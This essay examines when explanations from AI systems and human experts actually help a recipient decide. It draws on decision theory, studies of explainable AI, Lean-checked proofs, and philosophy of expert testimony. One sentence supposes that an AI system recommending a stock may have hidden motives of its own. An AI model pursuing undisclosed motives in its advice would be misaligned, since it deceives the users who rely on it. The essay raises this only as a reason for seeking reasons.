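Suppose the recipient is a surgeon who will operate only if she is at least 95 per cent sure that p is true. That threshold would make sense if an operation did 1 unit of good when p was true and 19 units of harm when it was false, since the expected good and harm are equal at 95 per cent. With only the source's word, she is 90 per cent sure, so she never operates. If she operated on 1,000 such patients anyway, she would help 900 and harm 100, for a net loss of 1,000 units.

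If she learns the method each time, she can operate on the 800 patients for whom the source used the sound method. She helps 784 of them, a gain of 784 units, and harms 16, a loss of 304 units, for a net gain of 480. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, the explanation adds 0.48 units per patient, although it does not raise her average confidence.

A surgeon who needed to be 99 per cent sure would never operate, and one who needed to be only 50 per cent sure would always operate. The explanation would change their confidence just as much, but it would not help them decide, because they would do the same thing whatever the explanation was.

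In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this point. A coherent agent, meaning one whose probabilities and preferences obey the standard axioms of decision theory, always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. On this view, a free explanation is at worst useless. *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

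The philosopher Sven Neth pointed out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's proof assumes the agent is certain she will respond to the evidence correctly. If she isn't certain, she can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. This applies to explanations in particular. A surgeon who knows that she falls for confident, well-told accounts may do better to ignore the explanation and act on the source's 90 per cent.

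### Explanations that the recipient could have worked out

The source with two methods gives the recipient information she couldn't have got from its conclusion, but many explanations of AI systems don't. For example, a program might classify a hotel review as fake and highlight the ten words that counted most towards that verdict. Somebody who has the review and the verdict could, in principle, run the same calculation and highlight the words herself.

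In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) gave a short proof that such an explanation cannot help an ideal reasoner. Their ideal reasoner knows exactly how reviews, verdicts and highlights relate to whether a review is fake, updates her beliefs perfectly, and always takes the best action.

1. The program computes the highlights from the review and the verdict by a fixed rule. For any given review and verdict, only one set of highlights is possible.
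2. The ideal reasoner has the review and the verdict, so she is certain which words the program will highlight. She would be equally certain if the review were fake and if it were genuine.
3. The likelihood ratio for the highlights is therefore 1, and her confidence that the review is fake doesn't change when she sees them.
4. Since her confidence is the same, the best action and its expected payoff are the same too. This is true of every review, so the highlights add nothing to her average payoff.

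An explanation of this kind is a *garbling* of the information the recipient already has, meaning that someone could produce it from that information without making any new observations. The statistician David Blackwell showed in the 1950s that a garbling is never more useful than the original information for any decision. This holds even if the garbling adds randomness, as long as the randomness is unrelated to the truth.

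The same argument applies to the program's verdict, which is also a garbling if the recipient has everything the program had. Guo and colleagues conclude that an ideal reasoner who can read the review has no use for the program's opinion of it. Anyone who finds an AI system's answers useful is not the ideal recipient the theorem describes, so the theorem can't show that the system's explanations are useless to her. It does show that any usefulness they have must come from some way in which she falls short of that ideal.

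The recipient may not have seen the inputs, in which case an explanation can give her information about them. The patient has not seen her scan, so she learns something new about it from the words "the scan shows a shadow". Similarly, someone who received the verdict on the hotel review without the review itself would learn ten of its words from the explanation.

The recipient may have the inputs but not know how the program uses them or how often it is right. If the program highlights the hotel's name and nothing the guest wrote, she learns that it may be judging hotels instead of reviews. An ideal reasoner would have known this already. To learn this from the highlights, though, the recipient needs some idea of what fake reviews look like, or at least of which clues are useful. Guo and colleagues noted that someone who knew nothing about how either the words or the verdicts relate to the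 truth would have no basis for judging the highlights. She would need an explanation that gave her the answer more directly, such as the probability that the verdict is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman found it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as explanations.

Or she may have all the information but be unable to work out the answer from it. Guo and colleagues described two such people. One perceives the inputs only imprecisely, and an explanation might help her take in the relevant part with less effort. The other has the right beliefs but chooses carelessly, perhaps because she is short of time. If the explanation highlights words she would have picked herself, that may help her decide whether to accept the program's answer.

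A mathematical proof is the extreme case. The axioms already settle whether the theorem is true, so a proof would add nothing for someone who could see all their consequences at once, but everyone else needs it. Roche and Sober's test has the same problem. Standard probability theory treats people as *logically omniscient*, meaning that they already know every truth of logic. If O logically implies H, the theory gives H the same probability whether or not anyone has noticed the implication, but a real person who notices it should become more confident in H. Roche and Sober agreed that screening off is a bad test for logical facts like this one, and such facts may make up much of what is useful in an explanation.

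### Three measures of an explanation's value

The theorem doesn't determine how much an explanation helps real people, so Guo and colleagues proposed three ways to measure it. They start with a decision that has a set of possible actions, a truth the person doesn't know, and a score for each combination of action and truth. R(V) is the average score an ideal reasoner would get with information V, and R(nothing) is her average score if she knows only how common each answer is.

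The *theoretic value*, R(inputs) − R(nothing), is the most anyone could gain from looking at the individual cases. The name is a little misleading, because the figure is the same for every explanation, good or bad. If nearly all hotel reviews were genuine, and an ideal reader could hardly do better than to call them all genuine, no explanation could help much.

The *human-complementary value* is R(inputs) − R(people's own decisions). The second term is how well the ideal reasoner does when she sees what people decided without the explanation and makes the best use of it. The difference is how much she could still gain from the inputs, using information that people have so far missed.

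The *behavioural value* is the average score of real people who get the explanation, minus the average score of people who don't. It can be negative. Hullman recommended checking the measures in this order, so that nobody runs an experiment on a task where explanations can't help.

Guo and colleagues tried the measures on four tasks. One was deciding whether to order a biopsy, based on hospital records and chest X-rays. A biopsy scored 1 if the patient was ill and 0 if not, and doing nothing scored 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what an ideal reasoner would score without seeing the patients' data. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the "human" decisions had captured almost none of the possible gain. But the researchers inferred those decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' written reports, so no doctor actually made them. They used blood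 tests to determine who was ill. The result is more useful for showing how the method works than as evidence about doctors.

R(inputs) is also technically difficult to estimate. Every X-ray is different, so a computer that memorised which patients were ill would appear to be an ideal reasoner. Guo and colleagues dealt with this by grouping similar cases and checking the results on cases they had held back. Their ceiling is therefore an estimate that depends on the grouping.

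For the other tasks they could compare the theory with behaviour. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without help, people got only about a fifth of the value that an ideal reader could have got from the text, which left plenty of room for improvement. Highlighting the words that influenced the program's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

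Highlighting words at random raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the real highlights may have been no better than the random ones. People can't have learned whether a review was fake from random highlights. Perhaps any highlighting made them more willing to agree with the program, or made them read more carefully. So a positive behavioural value does not show that people used the information in the explanation.

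In another experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative, which most readers can do without help. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions had missed, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues said their measures would have predicted this failure, though they calculated them after the results were in.

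In the last task, an auditor had to decide whether a language model had trained on toxic comments. The explanations described *features*, which are patterns that a separate program had found in the model's internal activity. The top three features held almost all the useful information, and adding more did not increase the largest possible gain. But the auditor gained nothing from one or two features, 2 points from three, and 4 points from five. Guo and colleagues took the remaining gap between the actual and possible gains to mean that the auditor wasn't making full use of the explanations. The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for people, who might do better or worse.

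### Rebuilding a model's answers from its explanations

Researchers can also measure the content of an explanation without anyone reading it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) reasoned that if an explanation really describes how a model uses its inputs, one should be able to make predictions from it.

They tested four popular methods for producing post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's outputs made afterwards. Suppose a model predicts from chemical measurements whether a wine is good. A *partial dependence plot* (PDP) shows, for each level of alcohol, what the model would predict on average if every wine had that level. *Accumulated local effects* (ALE) produces similar curves, but from small changes around the values that wines actually have. *SHAP* divides each prediction into positive or negative contributions from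 the measurements. *LIME* fits a simple linear model to the predictions for measurements close to those of one wine.

Selbæk and Hammer turned a set of curves into a predictor by reading off the heights of the alcohol curve, the acidity curve and so on for a new wine, and adding them to a constant. SHAP and LIME don't produce curves, so the researchers made them by averaging the results for wines with similar values. They did not train another model on top, because a powerful enough one could make up for a bad explanation. They used 13 real datasets and four types of model, and tested the predictors on data they had held back.

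They scored each predictor in two ways. *AUC* measures how well it predicts the real outcome, such as whether the wine is good. It is the chance that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *R²* measures how well the predictor reproduces the model's own outputs. A perfect copy scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

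| Predictor | Recovering the outcome (AUC) | Reproducing the model (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| The original models | 0.917 | |
| Additive curves fitted to the data | 0.900 | |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| Rebuilt from PDP | 0.890 | 0.702 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.883 | |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 | 0.713 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |
| Same guess every time | 0.500 | |

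The explanations contain a lot of information about the task, since the predictor rebuilt from SHAP gets about 95 per cent of the way from guessing to the original models. But a plain linear model, which involves no explanation, gets about 92 per cent of the way. Anyone with the data could therefore get most of the explanations' information about the outcome by simpler means. A recipient who already has the model's answer would do slightly worse on average if she replaced it with one rebuilt from the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer did not test whether having both the answer and the explanation is better than having the answer alone, which is what she would most want to know.

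Most of what gets lost is *interaction*, where the effect of one input depends on another. Two drugs may each be harmless alone but dangerous together. Adding up a curve for each drug can't show this, however accurately each curve describes the model. Selbæk and Hammer proved that when the inputs are statistically independent, the sum of the PDP curves is the best summary that any sum of separate curves could give, so whatever it misses is interaction. Consistent with this, SHAP did very slightly worse than PDP on made-up data with independent inputs. In real data the inputs are usually related, and PDP then relies on the model's predictions for combinations that hardly ever occur. SHAP reproduced the model better than PDP on 12 of the 13 real datasets.

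To check that the scores depended on the explanations' content, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the heights within each curve, so that the effect of low alcohol, for example, could end up attached to high alcohol. The R² for SHAP fell from 0.798 to −0.416, and the R² for the other methods also fell below zero. They then used damaged explanations to test five quality measures proposed by other researchers. Two of these, complexity and sparseness, rate explanations as better when they concentrate on a few inputs, and they rated the damaged explanation above the intact one about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer's own score rated the intact one higher 97 per cent of the time, about as often as the best of the existing measures.

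The predictor adds up any number of curves without mistakes. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledged that an explanation spreading its information over forty inputs would score well on their test but be useless to a person.

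## Checking the source's reasons for yourself

A student who says that 83 × 97 is 8,051 might explain that she subtracted 3 × 83 from 8,300. This is a process explanation, but it also gives supporting reasons, and anyone who can subtract 249 from 8,300 can check them. Someone who has done so no longer needs to know how often the student gets arithmetic right, or even whether she worked the answer out that way or copied it from a friend.

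### Argument and authority

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI, argued in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) that a source's authority matters much less once you have checked its argument yourself. He imagined a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener with nothing else to go on should believe the geologist. But if both give full technical cases that are equally good, and the listener looks up the references and finds that they hold up, the geologist has a small advantage at most.

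It doesn't work the other way round. If one speaker gives a good argument about physics and another gives a bad one, the listener should still prefer the good argument after learning that both speakers are physicists, or that both are clowns. Yudkowsky explained the difference with a causal diagram:

truth of the claim → arguments for the claim → expert's belief

True claims tend to have good arguments, and experts who see good arguments tend to believe the claims. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, even if the listener hasn't heard them. But if he already knows how good the arguments are, they screen off the expert's belief, which then has nothing to add:

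P(truth | argument and expert's belief) = P(truth | argument)

The equation applies only if the listener knows exactly how good the arguments are, and the diagram applies only if he has heard all the arguments that moved the expert. Usually neither is true. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the arguments people present are often only a small part of what convinced them. A doctor may mention a patient's cough and fever but also rely on thirty years of seeing similar patients, which she can't put into a sentence. The patient can then learn something from her belief about the reasons she left out. She is also more likely than a novice to know of any evidence against her conclusion, so the fact that she still believes it is stronger evidence that it is true.

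Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He thought people should trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from him, because Jaynes had fifty more years of experience. But he had also found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and on that point he trusted the algebra over Jaynes's authority.

A listener can also misjudge the arguments he does hear. Another commenter, writing 17 years later, noted that a single flaw can ruin an argument and that a partial check may not find it. Someone who follows nine of the ten steps in a proof still doesn't know whether the proof is valid. The commenter thought that popular cranks benefit from this, because their listeners wrongly believe they know enough to judge.

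A source can choose its reasons in a way that misleads even a recipient who checks each one perfectly. Suppose a drug company shows her three trials in which its drug beat a placebo. A drug that works succeeds in 80 per cent of such trials, and a useless one succeeds in 5 per cent by luck. If the company ran only these three trials, the likelihood ratio is 16 × 16 × 16, or about 4,100. But suppose it ran 60 and would always show her the best three. She would almost certainly see three successes if the drug worked, but she would also see them 58 per cent of the time if it didn't, so the ratio is only about 1.7. The three reports look the same whether the company ran three trials or 60, so she still needs to know whether it is honest, however carefully she reads them.

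### How reliable the source has to be

The psychologist Ulrike Hahn and her colleagues have a model of how the quality of the evidence and the reliability of the source combine. The recipient doesn't see the evidence, only a report of it. The source reports the evidence with probability h when it exists and with probability f when it doesn't, so

P(report | p) = P(evidence | p) × h + P(no evidence | p) × f

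and the same holds with "not p" in place of p. The likelihood ratio for the report is the first result divided by the second.

For example, a test result might occur for 80 per cent of safe drugs and 1 per cent of unsafe ones. Someone who saw the result herself would have a likelihood ratio of 80. If she instead heard about it from a source with h = 90 per cent and f = 10 per cent, she would get the report for 74 per cent of safe drugs and 10.8 per cent of unsafe ones, and the ratio would fall to about 6.9. Even if the evidence were conclusive, the source's reliability would limit the ratio to 90/10, or 9.

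People seem to reason roughly like this. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) gave participants short dialogues in which a man says that a drug is safe, citing either one experiment or fifty that he read about in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Participants found the argument more convincing when the evidence was stronger and when the source was better, and combining fifty experiments with *Science* had an additional effect, as Hahn's model predicts. The philosopher Douglas Walton had proposed that such an argument is only as strong as its weakest part, so the number of experiments would make no difference if they were reported in an email that nobody trusts. The ratings fit Hahn's model better, but they measure only how convincing people found the arguments, not whether they judged correctly.

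A similar calculation works for a recipient who can check the argument but may miss a mistake. Suppose a careful source gives sound arguments 95 per cent of the time and a careless source 50 per cent of the time. A sound argument has true premises and no bad steps, so its conclusion is true. The recipient accepts every sound argument but catches only some of the flawed ones. The table gives the probability that an argument is sound once it has passed her check.

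| Flawed arguments she catches | Careful source | Careless source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50% |
| Half | 97% | 67% |
| 80% | 99% | 83% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

If she catches 80 per cent of flawed arguments, then out of 100 arguments from the careless source she passes all 50 sound ones and 10 flawed ones, so 50 of the 60 she passes are sound. She should still prefer the careful source. The source's authority stops mattering only in the bottom row, where she catches every flaw.

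Checking one argument also helps her judge the source's other arguments. If she first thinks the source is as likely to be careful as careless, finding one flaw should lower her estimate of the chance that it is careful from 50 to 9 per cent, because the careless source produces ten times as many flaws.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs come closest to the bottom row, but people miss mistakes in those too. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented its model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that it was hard to tell whether they were correct without expert review. Later that year, on 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day there was also a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI published both on 26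 October.

A proof in Lean spells out every definition and every step. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. It checks even the obvious steps, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Anyone with the file can run the check without understanding the proof or knowing how the models found it.

You still have to trust a few things. The kernel could have a bug, though it is small and many people have examined it. More likely, the statement in the file doesn't mean what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. Somebody could define "wave" so narrowly that the theorem was true but trivial, and the kernel would accept it. An expert therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, and check that the proof assumes nothing beyond the usual axioms, but she doesn't have to read the steps in between.

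Uncertainty about how a proof came about need not make the theorem any less certain. Scientific American reported on another OpenAI proof, which showed that the Navier-Stokes equations for moving fluids sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and a colleague were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied it. The dispute affects who deserves credit, but whoever is right, the proof has passed Lean's check, which the magazine says "all but guarantees its correctness."

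Knowing that a proof is correct is different from understanding it. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a theorem about quantum parallel repetition and left a stronger version open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he wrote that he presumed OpenAI's proof of the stronger version was correct, since there was supposedly a Lean version, but that he would need time to digest it. OpenAI had also supplied a document about the reasoning, but he found it "interesting but opaque", and it wasn't what convinced him. He had only heard about the Lean version, so he was still partly taking somebody's word for it.

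### Being convinced without being told why

A cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else, including why it is true. Suppose Alice claims that she can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. She colours it in secret and covers every country. Bob picks a border, and Alice uncovers the countries on either side. If they differ, she covers them again, swaps the three colours around at random, and lets Bob pick another border.

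If no such colouring exists, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, Bob then has at least a 1 per cent chance of catching Alice in each round, and she has at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Because she keeps swapping the colours, Bob never learns how to colour the map. He can't convince anyone else, since a sceptic who watched a recording could suspect that he and Alice had agreed on the borders beforehand. A Lean proof, by contrast, can convince anybody who runs it, and a mathematician can study it to find out why the theorem is true.

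Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared zero-knowledge proofs to an oracle's predictions, which people can believe only for reasons unrelated to their content. They wanted AI systems to give reasons related to the content as well. For example, a user whose AI system recommends a stock should want to hear about the company's business, because the system may have other motives for recommending it. This is sensible for stocks, but Alice's zero-knowledge proof gives Bob an excellent reason to believe her, whatever her motives, without telling him anything about how to colour the map. It doesn't help him colour a different map, though.

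### When the reasons turn out to be bad

In his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), Galileo argued that the tides show that the earth moves. The earth spins once a day and circles the sun once a year. These two motions carry a place in the same direction at midnight and in opposite directions at noon. Galileo concluded that each part of the sea speeds up and slows down every day, which makes the water slosh like water in a barge that keeps changing speed. He thought so highly of this argument that he planned to name the book after the tides, until the Church's censors objected.

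Galileo was right that the earth moves, but his argument for it from the tides is wrong. It predicts one high tide a day, at about the same hour. Most coasts have two, and they come about 50 minutes later each day because they follow the moon. Galileo attributed the extra tide to the shape and depth of the sea, and he thought it childish of Johannes Kepler to suppose that the moon affected the water.

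Suppose a reader in 1632 was 30 per cent confident that the earth moved, went up to 60 after reading the argument about the tides, and then noticed its flaws. He should go back to about 30, like the patient who found out about the nurse's eight-ball. He might reasonably end up slightly lower, because if the most able defender of a moving earth had relied so heavily on a bad argument, perhaps there were no better ones. That would have been weak evidence, and in this case misleading. In the 1720s the astronomer James Bradley provided a much better argument when he found that the stars appear to shift slightly over the year because the earth is moving.

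### Whether good arguments persuade people

All this assumes that people can recognise a good argument, but they may just follow whoever sounds surest. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, ran four experiments to test this. In one, they gave students in Paris puzzles like the following. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much is the ball? Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. The students then read a printed argument from an earlier participant, with nothing to suggest how confident or expert that person was. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases, while those who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one switched in none of 35.

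Another puzzle allowed a stricter test. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 65 changed their minds after reading the argument for the right one, and 62 of those could then explain it correctly. People who had been very confident in the wrong answer switched about as often as the rest.

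The researchers then changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person. Now there really is no way to tell, and the same argument for "yes" is invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed her mind, so people were apparently responding to the argument's logic rather than its wording.

The other two experiments involved face-to-face discussion. Of the Swiss students who worked on the puzzle about Linda, 22 per cent got it right alone and 63 per cent after talking in small groups. All 11 groups in which somebody had started with the right answer adopted it, including four in which that person wasn't the most confident. Ten-year-olds did nearly as well on two arithmetic problems. In 12 groups the child with the right answer wasn't the most confident, and 11 of those groups still adopted the right answer.

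On a third problem, though, only 8 of 13 groups settled on the right answer, and confidence predicted the outcome about as well as correctness did. It was based on an old puzzle about a man who buys and sells the same horse twice. Adding up the payments gives the right answer, but children who had done this often failed to persuade the others.

Trouche and colleagues chose problems whose answers can be shown to be correct, so their results show what people can do under good conditions. Even then, more than half of the people with wrong answers did not change their minds after reading a single printed argument. Discussion may be important because people can ask questions and raise objections. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that a surprising right answer spread through large groups that could argue about it, but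 spread little or not at all when people could only show each other their answers. The benefit of discussion also varies with the task. In the experiments in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, groups were only modestly better than individuals at judging whether conclusions followed from their premises.

People may also lack the ideas they need to judge a source's reasons. Trouche and colleagues discussed an older study in which schoolchildren had to distinguish ordinary speed from speed of rotation to solve a problem. The wrong answer spread, possibly because the children who gave it had the better arguments given the physics they knew. Some of Galileo's readers could also be said to have had the better arguments given the physics they knew.

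### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld (2023) applied this idea to AI advice in *In Search of Verifiability*. They claimed that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Their test of success was *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI system together do better than either alone.

Their main example is a maze. An AI system says that there is a way through and draws the path as its explanation. Finding a path may take a long time, but a person can quickly check the drawn one by following it with a finger, however the system found it. If the path goes through a wall, she can ignore it and solve the maze herself. The check can show that the system's answer is right but not that it is wrong, because the maze may still have another path that works.

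With explanations like this, even a very poor system can be useful. Fok and Weld imagined a person who identifies 80 per cent of images correctly and an AI system that identifies 10 per cent. If she can always tell when the system is right, she accepts those answers and does the rest herself. Together they identify 82 per cent of the images correctly (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

Most explanations of AI systems describe how the system reached its answer but don't make the answer easy to check. Suppose a system calls a film review positive and highlights "the special effects wowed me". The highlight may faithfully show what produced the verdict, but the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. If the system is instead asked where Einstein was born and highlights "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the highlight is enough to confirm the answer. It would be enough even if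 the system had reached the answer another way, just as a proof is valid even if someone guessed the result first. Fok and Weld concluded that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether it helps someone check the answer.

They supported the claim with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the answer in five of the tasks, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did. In those three tasks, people working with the system did better than either people or the system alone even when they saw only its answers and confidence, without explanations.

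The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they made the table to account for existing results. Some of their decisions look debatable. Two of the studies asked people multiple-choice questions about long texts. In one, people read arguments for right and wrong answers. Fok and Weld counted this approach as not verifiable, and it failed. However, other people familiar with the text wrote the arguments, so the study didn't test an AI system's explanations. In the other study, people could talk with an AI system. Fok and Weld counted this approach as verifiable, and it succeeded. The conversation may have helped people check the answers, but it may also have helped in some other way.

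A fairer test would keep the task the same and change only how easy the answer is to check. Fok and Weld suggested one in which a maze has three exits and the question is which is closest. They conjectured that showing the path to the recommended exit would not help a person and the system together do better than either alone, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. The second conjecture seems less certain to me than it did to them, because a person could count the steps in each path but would still have to trust that the system had found the shortest one.

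Fok and Weld argue that checking explanations for bad reasoning is less useful than it sounds. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights something outside the lung, a doctor should worry. But systems often make mistakes for reasons that seem plausible, and then the explanation won't help her notice. A system may also be right for a bad reason, as Galileo was about the earth moving, so a doctor who rejected the diagnosis because of the highlight would sometimes reject a correct one. To avoid this, she has to read the scan from scratch, and then the explanation has saved her no time.

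## Judging experts whose reasons you cannot follow

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He also believed in relativity, but after a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" he doubted that he could ever follow the case for it. Most people are in this position about most of what they believe, and telling them to check the argument for themselves does not help.

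Hardwig thought that a person could rationally believe a claim without following an expert's reasons for it, if the person had good reasons to believe that the expert had good reasons to believe it. The person may never have looked into the question, may lack the talent to do so, and may not understand the expert's reasons even after hearing them. Hardwig argued that if this made the person irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

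Hardwig also made the odd claim that B's reasons are not evidence for p, because the case for p is no stronger after B learns that A has evidence than it was before. The experts' combined case is indeed no stronger, but if A is more likely to say p when it is true than when it is false, hearing A say it should make B more confident, just as the nurse's word made the patient more confident of a callback. Hardwig accepted that the dispute was partly about what "evidence" means. Either way, B's reasons depend on A's, so if B finds out that A was guessing, he should return to his earlier level of confidence.

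Often no single expert has all the reasons either. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent a combined 50 or so working years collecting the data, and five groups then searched more than two million photographs to find and measure 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a particular number in the paper. A full explanation of how the team reached its result would have had to come from dozens of people, none of whom could vouch for all of it.

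Hardwig concluded that a lay person may raise objections, but only experts can judge whether those objections are any good. Somebody whose objection still seems good to him may just have to accept that it isn't. But he can refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These are debunking explanations, and they are often much easier to follow than the expert's reasons. For example, a patient who can't read a heart trace can understand that his cardiologist owns shares in a pacemaker company.

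### Choosing between two experts

Hardwig thought that if experts disagree and nobody can say which is better, a lay person must suspend judgement or choose on some basis that isn't rational. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) was more hopeful in *Experts*. In one of his examples, a driver sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has no reason to doubt what he hears until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, and he can then stop believing the speaker without knowing anything about cars.

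Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice could find about two experts who contradict each other: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each, how qualified people and institutions rate their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

The arguments are the hardest to use. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman called *esoteric*, meaning that a novice is in no position to know whether they are true. The novice therefore seldom gets *direct argumentative justification*, which requires good grounds for accepting the premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion. But the novice may get *indirect argumentative justification*, by inferring from the way an expert argues that she knows more than her opponent and is therefore more likely to be right. Suppose she has a reply to every piece of evidence her opponent offers, and he has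 no reply to hers. The novice can't tell whether her replies are correct, but the best explanation for this pattern may be that she knows more.

Another explanation is that she is better at debating. Goldman conceded that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Suppose, for illustration, that an uncoached expert answers every objection 60 per cent of the time if she knows more than her opponent, and 20 per cent of the time if she knows less. Seeing her answer every objection then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of her knowing more. If coaching raises the two figures to 90 and 75 per cent, the ratio falls to 1.2, so the novice learns less from the debate.

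Even without coaching, the novice can only count things that sound like replies, and an expert willing to make them up can always produce more.

Experts' interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cited Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may explain the difference, but companies may also have paid mainly for studies of drugs they expected to look good.

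Saks (2023), who writes about expert evidence in court, mentions an experiment in which Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous some offenders were. All of them read the same files, but the researchers misled some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. A juror who can't judge the scores can still consider which side is paying the expert.

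### Counting the experts who agree

A novice might simply side with the majority. Goldman showed that how much a second opinion adds depends on how the second expert came to hold it. If experts X and Y both believe p, Y's agreement adds

P(Y believes p | X believes p, and p is true) / P(Y believes p | X believes p, and p is false)

to the recipient's calculation as a further likelihood ratio. If Y would be just as likely to follow X when X was wrong, the ratio is 1, and Y's opinion adds nothing. Goldman called such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. Y needn't copy X every time. She could do so only 40 per cent of the time, as long as the figure was the same whether X was right or wrong.

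Suppose X says p in 80 per cent of cases where p is true and 20 per cent of cases where it is false. A recipient who was 50 per cent confident in p should become 80 per cent confident after hearing X say it. The table gives her confidence after Y agrees, again with invented figures.

| How Y came to agree | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Confidence in p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated what X said | 90% | 90% | 80% |
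| Looked for flaws in X's reasons | 90% | 45% | 89% |
| Ran her own tests | 80% | 20% | 94% |

"I read X's report and agreed with it" and "I ran my own tests" are process explanations. The recipient can use them without understanding the report or the tests, as long as the explanations are true and she has some idea how good the tests are. Such information may be the most useful thing a process explanation can give someone who can't follow the reasoning.

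A small group of experts can outweigh a large one if its members reached their conclusions independently. Suppose each expert's word counts 4 to 1 in favour of what they say. If three experts each ran their own tests and say p, their combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1 in favour. If a hundred people say the opposite because one equally good expert told them to, their combined ratio is only 4 to 1 against. Goldman did not think that a novice should side with creation scientists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he assumed that they relied more on their leaders' opinions.

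The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how the experts influence each other may assume they don't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often share teachers or other influences. The retellings of the apple story would have misled anyone who followed Pollock's suggestion.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence, and that novices can sometimes check them. Anyone in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 will be able to see whether an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse there was correct. But a juror can't leave the courtroom to find out how often each witness has been right.

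### Whether the choice is arbitrary

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that judges and juries usually can't choose rationally between scientific experts. They can't weigh the science themselves, which is why they need experts. General rules of reasoning, such as looking for contradictions, seldom settle a dispute between two competent scientists. Demeanour is a bad guide, especially when lawyers hire witnesses for it. Credentials are better, but both sides can usually find a witness who has them, and judging which credentials matter takes some knowledge of the field.

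Brewer called the resulting choices *epistemically arbitrary*. A jury may pick the right expert, but for reasons that have little to do with her being right. He thought a verdict based on such a choice was not legally justified, and that people in court are owed better reasoning, which he called *intellectual due process*. He preferred a remedy in which whoever has the authority to decide the case also understands the science.

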